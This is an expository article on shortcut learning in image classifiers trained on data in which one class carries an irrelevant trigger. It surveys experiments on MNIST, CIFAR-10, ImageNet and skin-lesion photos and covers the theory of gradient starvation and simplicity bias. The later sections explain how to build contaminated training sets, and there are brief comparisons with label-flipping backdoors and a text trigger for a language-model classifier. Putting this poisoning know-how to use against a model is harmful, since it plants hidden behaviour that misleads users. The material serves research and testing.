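# Shortcut learning from contaminated class samples in image classifiers

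## What a contaminated class is and why it matters

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on an incidental feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. A simple way to produce it in an image classifier is to put the same irrelevant mark on many training images of a single class. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They pasted a mark covering three of an image's 784 pixels into the top-left corner of 70% of the images of the digit 8, left the labels unchanged, and trained a small neural network to name the digit. When they then pasted the mark onto every test image, the network lost about 30% of the accuracy it had on the unmarked versions.

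The network could still recognise most digits, but it had also learned something like "a mark in the corner counts towards 8", and on a good part of the test images this seems to have outweighed the shape. Accuracy alone does not show how many of the wrong answers were 8s. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, looked at the wrong answers in a similar experiment. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of that digit's images, trained a network, and tested it on a held-out set in which every image was coloured. The networks showed a strong tendency to assign coloured images to the contaminated digit when that digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9, but had barely learned the colour, if at all, when it was 2 or 4.

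### How training lets the mark in

A classifier of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class. The training program feeds in a small batch of labelled images, computes a loss that measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then takes the next batch. Linhardt and colleagues used batches of 128 images and went through the whole training set five times. With N training images x, their labels y and the weights θ, the goal is to

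minimise (1/N) Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over θ,

where f(x; θ) is the network's output for one image and L is the loss on that image. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation; "standard training" is a plainer name for it. Nothing in the formula refers to which part of the image the scores come from. As Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, point out, if some irrelevant part of the input predicts the label about as well as the whole input does on the training data, a function of that part alone may be enough to bring the loss down.

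The trigger is the irrelevant mark, and the contaminated class is the class whose training images carry it. The core feature is the image content that determines the class, such as the two stacked loops of an 8. Which features are core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of landbird and waterbird photographs, where the background is irrelevant to classifying a bird by its own characteristics but relevant to classifying it by habitat. The survey calls any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label spurious, and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. A model trained on a contaminated data set therefore may not learn a shortcut, as the digits 2 and 4 suggest.

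### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal it

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images held back from training. Often they collected all the images together and split them at random, so the test images have the same flaw. If 70% of the training 8s carry the mark and no other digit does, the same will be roughly true of the test images. The rule "marked, therefore 8" is then correct on every test image it applies to, so it cannot lower the score and may well raise it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, add that the validation images, which developers use to choose between models and settings, often share the flaw. A model that relies on the shortcut can therefore pass both model selection and the final test.

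Removing the trigger from the test set does little to expose the shortcut. On a clean test set, where no image carries the trigger, the shortcut is never activated, and at worst the model misses some unmarked members of the contaminated class. Linhardt and colleagues worry about someone who obtains a model trained by a third party, has only clean images to check it with, and finds that it is accurate and appears to look at the right parts of the picture. A triggered test set, which contains the same test images with the trigger added to all of them, exposes the shortcut.

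Skin cancer diagnosis shows what can be at stake. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied photographs from the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG16, to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions that it classified as benign, was 0.750 on the full test set. It was 0.999 on benign images with a patch and 0.537 on those without, so the network raised a false alarm on nearly half of the benign lesions that had no patch. The patches explain only part of this gap. When the researchers painted over them with artificial skin, specificity on those images fell to 0.788, still well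 above 0.537, so the lesions beside patches probably tend to be easier to recognise as benign.

The opposite error, classifying a malignant lesion as benign, is more dangerous. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, the network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it caught, dropped from 0.886 to 0.191. They also trained a second network after painting over every patch in the training set. Its sensitivity dropped from 0.839 to 0.512 when the patches were added, though it can hardly have learned that patches mean benign. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may have affected this network because they were unfamiliar. Some of the first network's drop may have a similar cause, but its drop was about twice as large, and the shortcut is the obvious explanation for the difference.

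### Contamination rate and share of the whole set

The contamination rate, p, is the share of the contaminated class's training images that carry the trigger. The trigger rate in other classes, q, is the share of training images in all other classes combined that carry it, and is often zero. In the MNIST case, p is 70% and q is 0%.

p is the share of the contaminated class's images that carry the trigger, which can differ widely from the share of the whole training set that does. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. If 25% of the airplane images carry a trigger, that is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the training set. When q is zero, the share of the whole set is p multiplied by the contaminated class's share of all images.

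| Contaminated class | Trigger | p | Share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 in MNIST (Linhardt and colleagues) | Three-pixel mark | 70% | about 7% |
| Airplane in CIFAR-10 (Anders and colleagues) | Grey patch | 25% | 2.5% |
| Carton in ImageNet (Linhardt and colleagues) | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | about 0.04% |
| Benign lesion in ISIC (Nauta and colleagues) | Coloured patch | 46% | 41% |

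The ImageNet figure counts only carton images and assumes that cartons are an average-sized class among the collection's 1,000. Cartons and benign lesions have nearly the same p, but their shares of the whole set differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. A percentage of "poisoned images" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a percentage of the class or of the whole set.

The reason for keeping p and q apart becomes clear from a short calculation. Suppose the contaminated class has n training images and all other classes together have m. The trigger then appears on pn images of the contaminated class and on qm others. Among all triggered images, the share that belongs to the contaminated class is

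pn / (pn + qm).

If q is zero, this equals 1 for every p above zero. Within the training set, a grey patch on 50 of the 5,000 airplanes (p = 1%) and on no other image is as reliable a sign of an airplane as a patch on all 5,000. But p determines how much of the class the patch covers. At p = 25%, the rule "patch, therefore airplane" correctly identifies a quarter of the airplane images, and the network needs core features for the rest. Coverage seems to affect what a network learns. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted a microscope-lens artifact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion data set and trained a separate network at each of ten rates. They found that reliance on the artifact grew with the rate.

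When q is above zero, the trigger is a weaker sign, but networks may still use it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, noticed that doctors often lay a ruler next to a lesion they believe to be cancerous. They counted a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, though they call the count very rough. With the class sizes that Nauta and colleagues give for the same archive, only about a quarter of the images with a ruler would be malignant, compared with 11% of all images. Rieger and colleagues report that their networks learned to exploit the ruler anyway.

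### Where triggers come from

Many triggers get into a data set by accident. The best-known nickname for this problem is "Clever Hans", after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended cues in people's posture and expression.

The machine counterpart is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About one-fifth of its horse pictures have such a tag in a corner. One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Heatmaps of the pixels that drove its decisions mostly highlighted the tag. Removing the tag from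 horse pictures considerably weakened the model's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The other model was a neural network with similarly high test accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its decision almost unchanged. The same contaminated class thus produced a shortcut in one model and apparently none in the other, although the network did recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and for many years neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed the tags.

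Researchers also contaminate a class on purpose while keeping the labels correct, as in the MNIST and melanoma experiments. Unlike with accidental contamination, they then know which images carry the trigger and can set p themselves. Published set-ups differ considerably in the trigger, the data set and the rate.

In a label-flipping backdoor, by contrast, an attacker puts the trigger on images of other classes and changes their labels to a target class, so that the trained model will assign any image with the trigger to that class. Anders and colleagues built one data set of each kind from CIFAR-10, using the same grey patch of three by three pixels. In the first, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images. In the second, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". Although its percentage is smaller, the second data set has more patched images (5,000, compared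 with 1,250), and most of them presumably show something other than an airplane.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts backdoors as shortcuts, which fits its definition, because the model relies on a trigger that is irrelevant to the task. But relabelled and correctly labelled images train the network differently. If a frog with the patch is relabelled "airplane", only the patch agrees with the label, so the network must either let the patch override the frog or memorise the image to fit that label. If the image is a correctly labelled airplane, the network can use the wings and fuselage and ignore the patch. Anders and colleagues conclude that accidental artifacts influence a model significantly less than backdoors do and are harder to detect. Their CIFAR-10 experiment tested only detection, so the claim about influence rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning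 is plausible, but a result about backdoors needs a fresh test before anyone applies it to a class with correct labels.

Several research communities study the same failure under different names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation, the Clever Hans effect, confounding and group robustness. Delzer and Bender observe that researchers mostly cite work from their own community.

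## How training comes to favour the trigger over the real content

Relying on a trigger is often a faster way to lower the training loss than learning the core feature. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that learn by gradient steps. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total, called the score, into a probability:

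f(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, so the inputs with score zero form the decision boundary between the two classes. Training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))] + (γ/2)‖w‖².

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The last term discourages large weights. (Anders and colleagues write the labels as −1 and +1, but this formula needs 0 and 1.)

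Anders and colleagues train a classifier on points in a plane. Classes A and B lie apart along the vertical axis, which stands for the core feature. Without a trigger, 25 passes through the data produce a horizontal boundary halfway between the classes. They then shift some class A points to the right, so that the horizontal axis stands for the trigger, and train again. The new boundary is tilted. Every training point is still on the correct side, so training accuracy does not reveal the change. But a class B point that moves far enough to the right now crosses the boundary and is classified as A.

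### The same example in numbers

A toy version with invented numbers shows how the tilt arises. Suppose there are only four training images, each with a core value and a trigger value. The two images of class A have core value 1, and one of them also has trigger value 3. The two images of class B have core value −1 and no trigger. The contamination rate p is therefore 50% and q is zero. Let y be 1 for class A and 0 for class B, leave out b and the penalty on large weights, and start with both weights at zero. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds to each weight the average, over the four images, of

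(y − f(x)) × (the image's value on that feature).

The first factor, the error on the image, starts at 0.5 in size for all four images. Each image therefore contributes 0.5 to the core weight, so the average is also 0.5. Only the triggered image contributes to the trigger weight. It contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the average across the four images is 0.375.

| Steps taken | Core weight | Trigger weight | Error on A without trigger | Error on A with trigger | Score of a B image with the trigger added |
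|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.06 | +0.62 |
| 13 | 2.30 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

After one step the classifier labels all four training images correctly, but it would assign a B image with the trigger to class A. The error on the triggered image has fallen much faster than the error on the matching image without the trigger. From then on the triggered image adds less to the core weight, even though the two images have the same core content.

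The other three images keep raising the core weight, and by the thirteenth step the triggered B image is classified correctly again. Recovery is this quick because the core feature here is a single clean number. An image classifier has to build that feature from many pixels, which takes longer, and a large network can also remove the remaining errors by memorising images.

### Gradient starvation

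What happened to the triggered image is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). When a network classifies images well using one feature, its errors on them shrink, leaving too little gradient for it to learn another feature in the same images.

Their mathematical model is close to a contaminated class. Every image of one class has a first feature, a fraction p of them also has a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. If the first feature is the core feature and the second is the trigger, the theorem runs against the usual story: the more frequent feature starves the rarer one, so the core feature should starve the trigger. Suppose training stops once the network gives every image of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. An input that has only the trigger then gets at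 most

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^p).

For a required confidence of 99.99%, this limit is 99% at p = 50% but only 72% at p = 10%. A test image from another class also has core content that counts against the contaminated class, so a rare trigger should seldom outweigh it. However, the derivation assumes that the two features are equally strong. Under that assumption, the trigger value in the four-image example would be 1 instead of 3, and the triggered B image would score −0.38 after the first step and never be misclassified. A trigger that only some of the class's images carry therefore needs another advantage over the core feature.

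Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a standard deep network on photographs of cats and dogs, after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. It scored 100% on test images with the same alteration and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They attribute this to frequency, since brightness distinguishes the classes in every picture and whiskers are visible in only some. But brightness is also much easier to detect than whiskers, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

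Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea further in *Gradient Starvation*. They say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing feature 1's strength, s₁, weakens the trained network's response to feature 2, z₂, so that dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength when a very wide network, which behaves almost linearly in its weights, trains on cross-entropy loss. In a small demonstration, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that did not use the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and common regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

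Their best-known image test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A network with standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately made wrong, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better guide in training, and even a perfectly rational learner would have preferred it.

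### Simplicity bias

An experiment can show that ease of learning matters in its own right only if it offers the network an easy and a hard feature that predict the label equally well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) ran such experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if one class has only negative values and the other only positive ones, while classes that alternate along the axis in five blocks require four pieces.

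One experiment trained networks on data with one simple feature, which separated the classes with a single cut, and many complex features, in which the classes alternated across five blocks of values. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. After training, scrambling the simple feature's values across the test inputs reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the data.

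The image version placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a 0 above a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, classified these images perfectly but relied only on the digit. Swapping the photographs did not change their output, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

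Shah and colleagues call this extreme simplicity bias. How far it extends to ordinary images is uncertain. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition, and they define it rigorously only for networks with one hidden layer. But a pasted trigger is close to the artificial case, because a mark that always covers the same pixels with the same values takes one cut to detect, while the shape of an 8 surely takes more.

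### Predictive and available features

A network may rely on a feature because the feature reliably indicates the label in the training data, or because the network can easily extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity and availability. The researchers generated data with one core and one shortcut feature and varied the two properties independently. To make a feature more available, they either multiplied its values by a larger factor or passed it through fewer layers of scrambling. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, and counted only the excess as bias, because some use of a correlated feature is correct.

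When two features each predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were clearly biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks without non-linear units showed little bias.

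Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one of the two features. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, favoured the larger shape, sometimes even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. They also used photographs of landbirds and waterbirds in which the bird almost always determined the label. As they made the background more predictive in training, accuracy fell on test images where the bird and background did not match, much further than it would for the statistically best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped the classifier recognise the birds.

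Their mathematical analysis supports the same conclusion. It predicts that, given two equally predictive features, a linear network will prefer neither, while a network with rectified linear units (ReLU), the usual non-linear kind, will prefer the more available one. The analysis relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so it shows the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

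Size in the image is only one source of availability. The mark that misled the digit classifier of Linhardt and colleagues covered three pixels. Its advantage was probably that it never varied. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a theory that fits this. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table that records, for every pair of training images, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set that a very wide network learns independently of each other. With squared-error loss, the error along a pattern shrinks as

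e^(−ηκt),

where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means fast learning. Triggered images all share the same few pixels, so a step on one of them also improves the output on the rest. Handwritten 8s overlap less exactly, and steps on them reinforce each other less.

Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that large clusters of similar inputs produce large eigenvalues. They also examined a small convolutional network trained to separate MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a three-by-three-pixel patch on 95% of one class and 5% of the other. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch. When they varied its size from one pixel to seven by seven in another small network, larger patches were more available. But about half of all images in this data set have the patch. A trigger on a quarter of the images in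 one of ten classes forms a far smaller cluster, so the theory predicts that the network will learn it more slowly unless the mark is strong enough to compensate.

### What the untriggered images do

A trigger in one contaminated class cannot sort the entire training set, unlike the altered brightness in the cat and dog pictures or the digit above the car or truck. With p at 70% in MNIST, 30% of the 8s are unmarked, and the trigger doesn't help the network tell a 3 from a 5. The network can lower its loss on the unmarked images only by learning shapes or by memorising the images one at a time. This is why accuracy on a clean test set usually stays high.

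The absence of the trigger is also evidence, since by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that an image belongs to the contaminated class by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 0.3 here. A network that learns this will classify unmarked digits as 8s slightly too rarely, but that should matter only when the shape is ambiguous.

If untriggered images are rare, a large network can memorise them instead of learning the core feature, because it has enough adjustable weights to fit individual images by their incidental details. Once it has done so, the error on those images is close to zero and they stop contributing gradient, as the triggered images did earlier. The recovery in the four-image example then stops early. Training accuracy looks perfect, but the memorised details don't help the network classify new images.

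An experiment by Shah and colleagues appears to show networks doing this. They made the simple feature noisy, so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, and left each complex feature perfectly predictive. Their networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data and about 95% on new data. Scrambling the simple feature still reduced their accuracy to chance, so they had not learned the complex features, and memorisation is the obvious explanation for the extra training accuracy. The same probably happened in Colored MNIST, where colour and shape together cannot fully account for the training accuracy of 91.1%.

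This can reduce accuracy on natural images. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. Average test accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 40.4%.

Two-class experiments like these may overstate the danger when only one of many classes is contaminated. At p = 95%, only 250 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training airplanes lack the trigger, and a network could plausibly memorise them. But it still has to distinguish birds from ships and trucks by their content, and some of what it learns there should help it recognise airplanes. When q is above zero, some images from other classes also carry the trigger, which makes them exceptions to the shortcut. If the network memorises those, its training errors disappear and the shortcut remains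 for every new image with the trigger.

### When the core feature is learned, and whether the trigger is forgotten

The account so far suggests that a classifier learns the trigger first and the core feature second. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested this in *Complexity Matters* by tracking both features through training. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature is a complicated function of one part of the string, and it determines the label. The second feature is a simpler function of another part, and it agrees with the label with probability λ. Unlike a trigger in one contaminated class, this second feature is equally strong evidence for both classes.

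The order in which the network learned the two features depended on the kind of function. With parity functions, which multiply all the relevant values together, using only some of the values doesn't improve the network's predictions. The network learned the simpler parity first and the core feature clearly later. With staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length, the network can improve one term at a time, and it learned both features at the same time. Removal methods that identify the shortcut by what a network learns first rely on the order seen with parity functions.

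In both cases the simpler feature delayed the core feature, and a short calculation by Qiu and colleagues shows by how much. Once part of the network uses the simpler feature as well as possible, it gives probability λ to the label that this feature indicates. On the share λ of inputs where that label is correct, the remaining error is 1 − λ. On the other inputs, a share of 1 − λ, the error is λ. The gradient for the core feature is therefore proportional to

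λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without any correlation, λ is one half and this expression equals one half, so correlation multiplies the gradient by 4λ(1 − λ). The gradient is 36% of its normal size at λ = 0.9 and 4% at λ = 0.99. This calculation changes for a contaminated class with q = 0, where the trigger always predicts the label. The error on triggered images can then fall towards zero, and as it does, the gradient for the core feature comes increasingly from untriggered images.

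When Qiu and colleagues supplied unlimited fresh inputs, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly despite the delay, even at λ = 0.99. With a fixed training set, slower learning meant worse final performance, as one would expect if the network memorised the training examples before it learned the core feature.

Learning the core feature did not erase the simpler one. The hidden units divided into two groups, one for each feature, and at high λ the group for the simpler feature kept its weights to the end of training. Only at low λ, around 0.6, did it fade. The loss explains why. Let γc be the strength with which the network's output follows the core feature and γs the strength with which it follows the simpler one. With σ as before, the loss is

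−λ log σ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log σ(γc − γs).

For any finite γc, the best value of γs is above zero. At λ = 0.9 it is 2.2 when the network does not yet use the core feature, and it falls to about 1.1, half its starting value, as γc grows large. (Solving the equation gives this limit, not zero as Qiu and colleagues write.) A network can therefore keep the shortcut and still classify correctly, as long as γc is larger than γs. Likewise, a trigger may continue to shift a well-trained classifier's scores even when it no longer changes many of the answers.

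Lim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. For a linear network that has finished training on squared error, with clusters in perpendicular directions, they show that the influence of a cluster's feature is

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its average input and v is the average variance within clusters. If the images within each cluster were identical, v would be zero and the share would make no difference. Real images vary. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, to take invented values, a cluster with 45% of the data has about five times the influence of one with 5%. Because this result involves no cross-entropy loss, gradient starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues describe it cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

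### Networks that start with useful features

Many image classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which can already extract a wide range of visual features, so pretraining should make the core feature more available. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised ResNet-50 networks on images that paired a car or truck with an easier picture, such as a handwritten digit. The pretrained networks relied less on the easy picture throughout training and tolerated much stronger correlations. On the photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, the randomly initialised networks did not learn to recognise the birds.

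Pretraining does not remove the problem. When Lim and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on the bird photographs and on CelebA, its test predictions matched the shortcut better than the true label in both cases. Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained models were sensitive to how available the background was. A pretrained network has also already learned to extract colours, textures and printed text, so a watermark may be as available to it as the object in the picture.

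These image experiments used fully connected or convolutional networks, so they are weaker evidence about vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine them. A small trigger may fall entirely within one patch, which could make it easier or harder for a transformer to learn than for a convolutional network.

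## Building a contaminated training set

Pasting a trigger onto some images takes a few lines of code, but it is harder to ensure that the network learns the trigger and that a later test can distinguish the shortcut from other causes of error. The steps, in order, are to choose the class, the trigger, and the trigger's position and opacity; set p and q; store an untouched copy of every image and a mask of the trigger; split the data; train the network; and train a second network on clean data for comparison.

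### Published set-ups

Besides MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers have contaminated two medical data sets. ISIC 2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. The Pediatric Bone Age data set contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which researchers sort into five age classes. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde et al., 2023) contaminates one class in each of these sets and one in ImageNet. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2023) pastes the words "Clever Hans" into images from the same two medical sets. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer et al., 2024) uses FunnyBirds, software that assembles 3D birds from five parts and places them in scenes with background objects.

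| Data set | Contaminated class | Trigger | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit 8 | Three-pixel corner mark | 70% | Linhardt and colleagues |
| Colored MNIST | Each digit in turn | Colour | 20% | Anders and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane | Grey patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 25% | Anders and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Tench, a freshwater fish | Timestamp | 50%, plus relabelled images | Dreyer and colleagues |
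| FunnyBirds | Class 0 of ten | One to ten background objects | 50% | Bareeva and colleagues |
| Bone Age | 92–137 months | Raised brightness | 20% | Dreyer and colleagues |
| Bone Age | 0–46 months | "Clever Hans" text | 50% | Pahde and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 | Melanoma | "Clever Hans" text | 10% | Pahde and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 | Melanoma | Message hidden in the pixel values | 8% or 12.5%, depending on the network | Dreyer and colleagues |
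| ImageNet | Carton | Watermark and web address | 43.8%, natural | Linhardt and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Mountain bike | Grey frame | 2.8%, natural | Linhardt and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 | Nevus (mole) | Coloured patch | 1.5%, natural | Linhardt and colleagues |

The nevus rate is far below the 46% that Nauta and colleagues found among benign lesions, presumably because ISIC 2019 is a different selection of images.

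Natural triggers show what real contamination looks like, but they are awkward to experiment with because the researcher cannot change p and has to find the triggered images first. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so 2.8% of the mountain bikes is only about 36 pictures, and Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the frame has little effect on the network they tested. Natural triggers also occur together with other features. Anders and colleagues found rounded picture corners in ImageNet's "stole" class, but every picture with such corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no set of examples could isolate the corners. Some carton images have two marks, a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle and a web address in the corner. The address also occurs in other classes, so its q is above zero.

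### Choosing the class

A network is more likely to learn a shortcut for a class that closely resembles others, because the core feature is harder to learn. Bareeva and colleagues designed bird classes 0 to 3 to differ only in the beak, so a background object is a much easier sign of class 0 than anything on the bird. Linhardt and colleagues applied the same idea to testing. They had the network distinguish cartons only from crates, envelopes or packets, because they did not expect a natural watermark to cause much confusion between unrelated classes. Both designs make an effect easier to see, but probably also larger than it would be with less similar classes.

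The choice of class may also affect whether contamination has any effect, as the weak results for the digits 2 and 4 in Colored MNIST suggest. However, Anders and colleagues gave each digit its own colour, so either the digit or the colour could be responsible. Repeating the experiment with several classes and a single trigger would separate the two explanations.

### Local and whole-image triggers

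A local trigger, such as a patch or a timestamp, covers a known part of the picture. A whole-image trigger changes every pixel. Dreyer and colleagues brightened X-rays by replacing each pixel value v, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with

0.7v + 0.3 × 255.

Black becomes dark grey (about 77) and white stays white, as if a white layer at 30% opacity covered the picture. This brightens the image and also reduces its contrast by 30%, and a network could learn either change.

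Their other whole-image trigger is almost invisible. They hid a text in the skin photographs by overwriting the last two or three binary digits of each pixel value. Overwriting three digits shifts a value by at most 7 out of 255. After training with the message in 8% of the melanoma images, VGG-16 classified 76.2% of the clean test images correctly but only 34.9% of the triggered ones. The pattern may be easy to learn because it is regular. The binary codes for the letters a to z all begin with the same three digits, and the images are 224 pixels wide, a multiple of eight, so these digits line up in stripes. Such a message has to be inserted after resizing, and the images saved in a lossless format, because interpolation or JPEG compression would scramble it.

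The main argument for a local trigger is that it occupies a specific region of the image. Researchers can check whether a heatmap falls on that region, and some removal methods need a mask of it so that the network can be made to ignore it. For whole-image triggers, Dreyer and colleagues had to use masks that covered the full picture, including the hand or lesion. But real data sets also contain differences in lighting, scanner settings and image processing, and researchers can learn little about those from experiments with patches alone.

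Local triggers may also have a stronger effect. Using their MNIST network, Linhardt and colleagues compared the corner mark with blurring the digit, shifting its colour and removing its lower part, all at the same rate. Accuracy fell most with the two local changes, the mark and the removal. They suggest that a convolutional filter can easily pick up a local mark. The comparison used one small network and one data set, so the order could differ elsewhere.

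A pretrained network's earlier learning also affects whether it develops a shortcut. In the clearest example, which uses text, Linhardt and colleagues appended the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to 25% of the positive movie reviews in a training set. The resulting classifier's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing, when every test review ended with that sentence. Without the word "unrefined", the shortcut did not develop. The language model splits that word into pieces, one of which is "fine", and it seems to have already associated "fine" with sentiment. Image triggers may behave similarly, so an experimenter should check that the network has learned a trigger before testing any method for removing it.

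### Position, opacity and cropping

Pasting a trigger means blending it into the picture:

x′ = (1 − αm)x + αmz.

Here x is the original pixel value and z is the trigger's value at that pixel. The mask m is 1 inside the trigger and 0 outside, and α is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Anders and colleagues use the same kind of formula. The pixel changes by αm(z − x), so a trigger that resembles the background hardly changes the image. For example, a solid black timestamp (z = 0) lowers a pixel value of 200 by 200, but a value of 10 by only 10. Dreyer and colleagues encountered this problem with timestamps on dark backgrounds and with brightening on X-rays that were already bright. Such images count towards p even though the trigger is barely visible in them. Light text with a dark outline avoids the problem.

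A solid trigger is easier to learn, while a transparent one looks more like a real watermark and hides less of the picture. Copying a natural watermark requires removing its old background, as Linhardt and colleagues did with the carton marks, so that part of the carton isn't copied too.

A fixed position is simple to mask and probably the easiest to learn, but it isn't necessary. Pahde and colleagues varied the size, position and rotation of their text at random, and VGG-16 still learned it from 10% of the melanoma images. Its accuracy fell from 86.9% on the original test set to 19.1% when every image had the text. Some of that loss may instead come from the text covering medically informative parts of the picture, a risk of random placement that they point out. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, a green box hides most of a bird's beak. If the trigger covers the core feature, even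 a network without any shortcut will make mistakes. Linhardt and colleagues avoided this with the mountain bike frame by shrinking each test picture to fit inside it.

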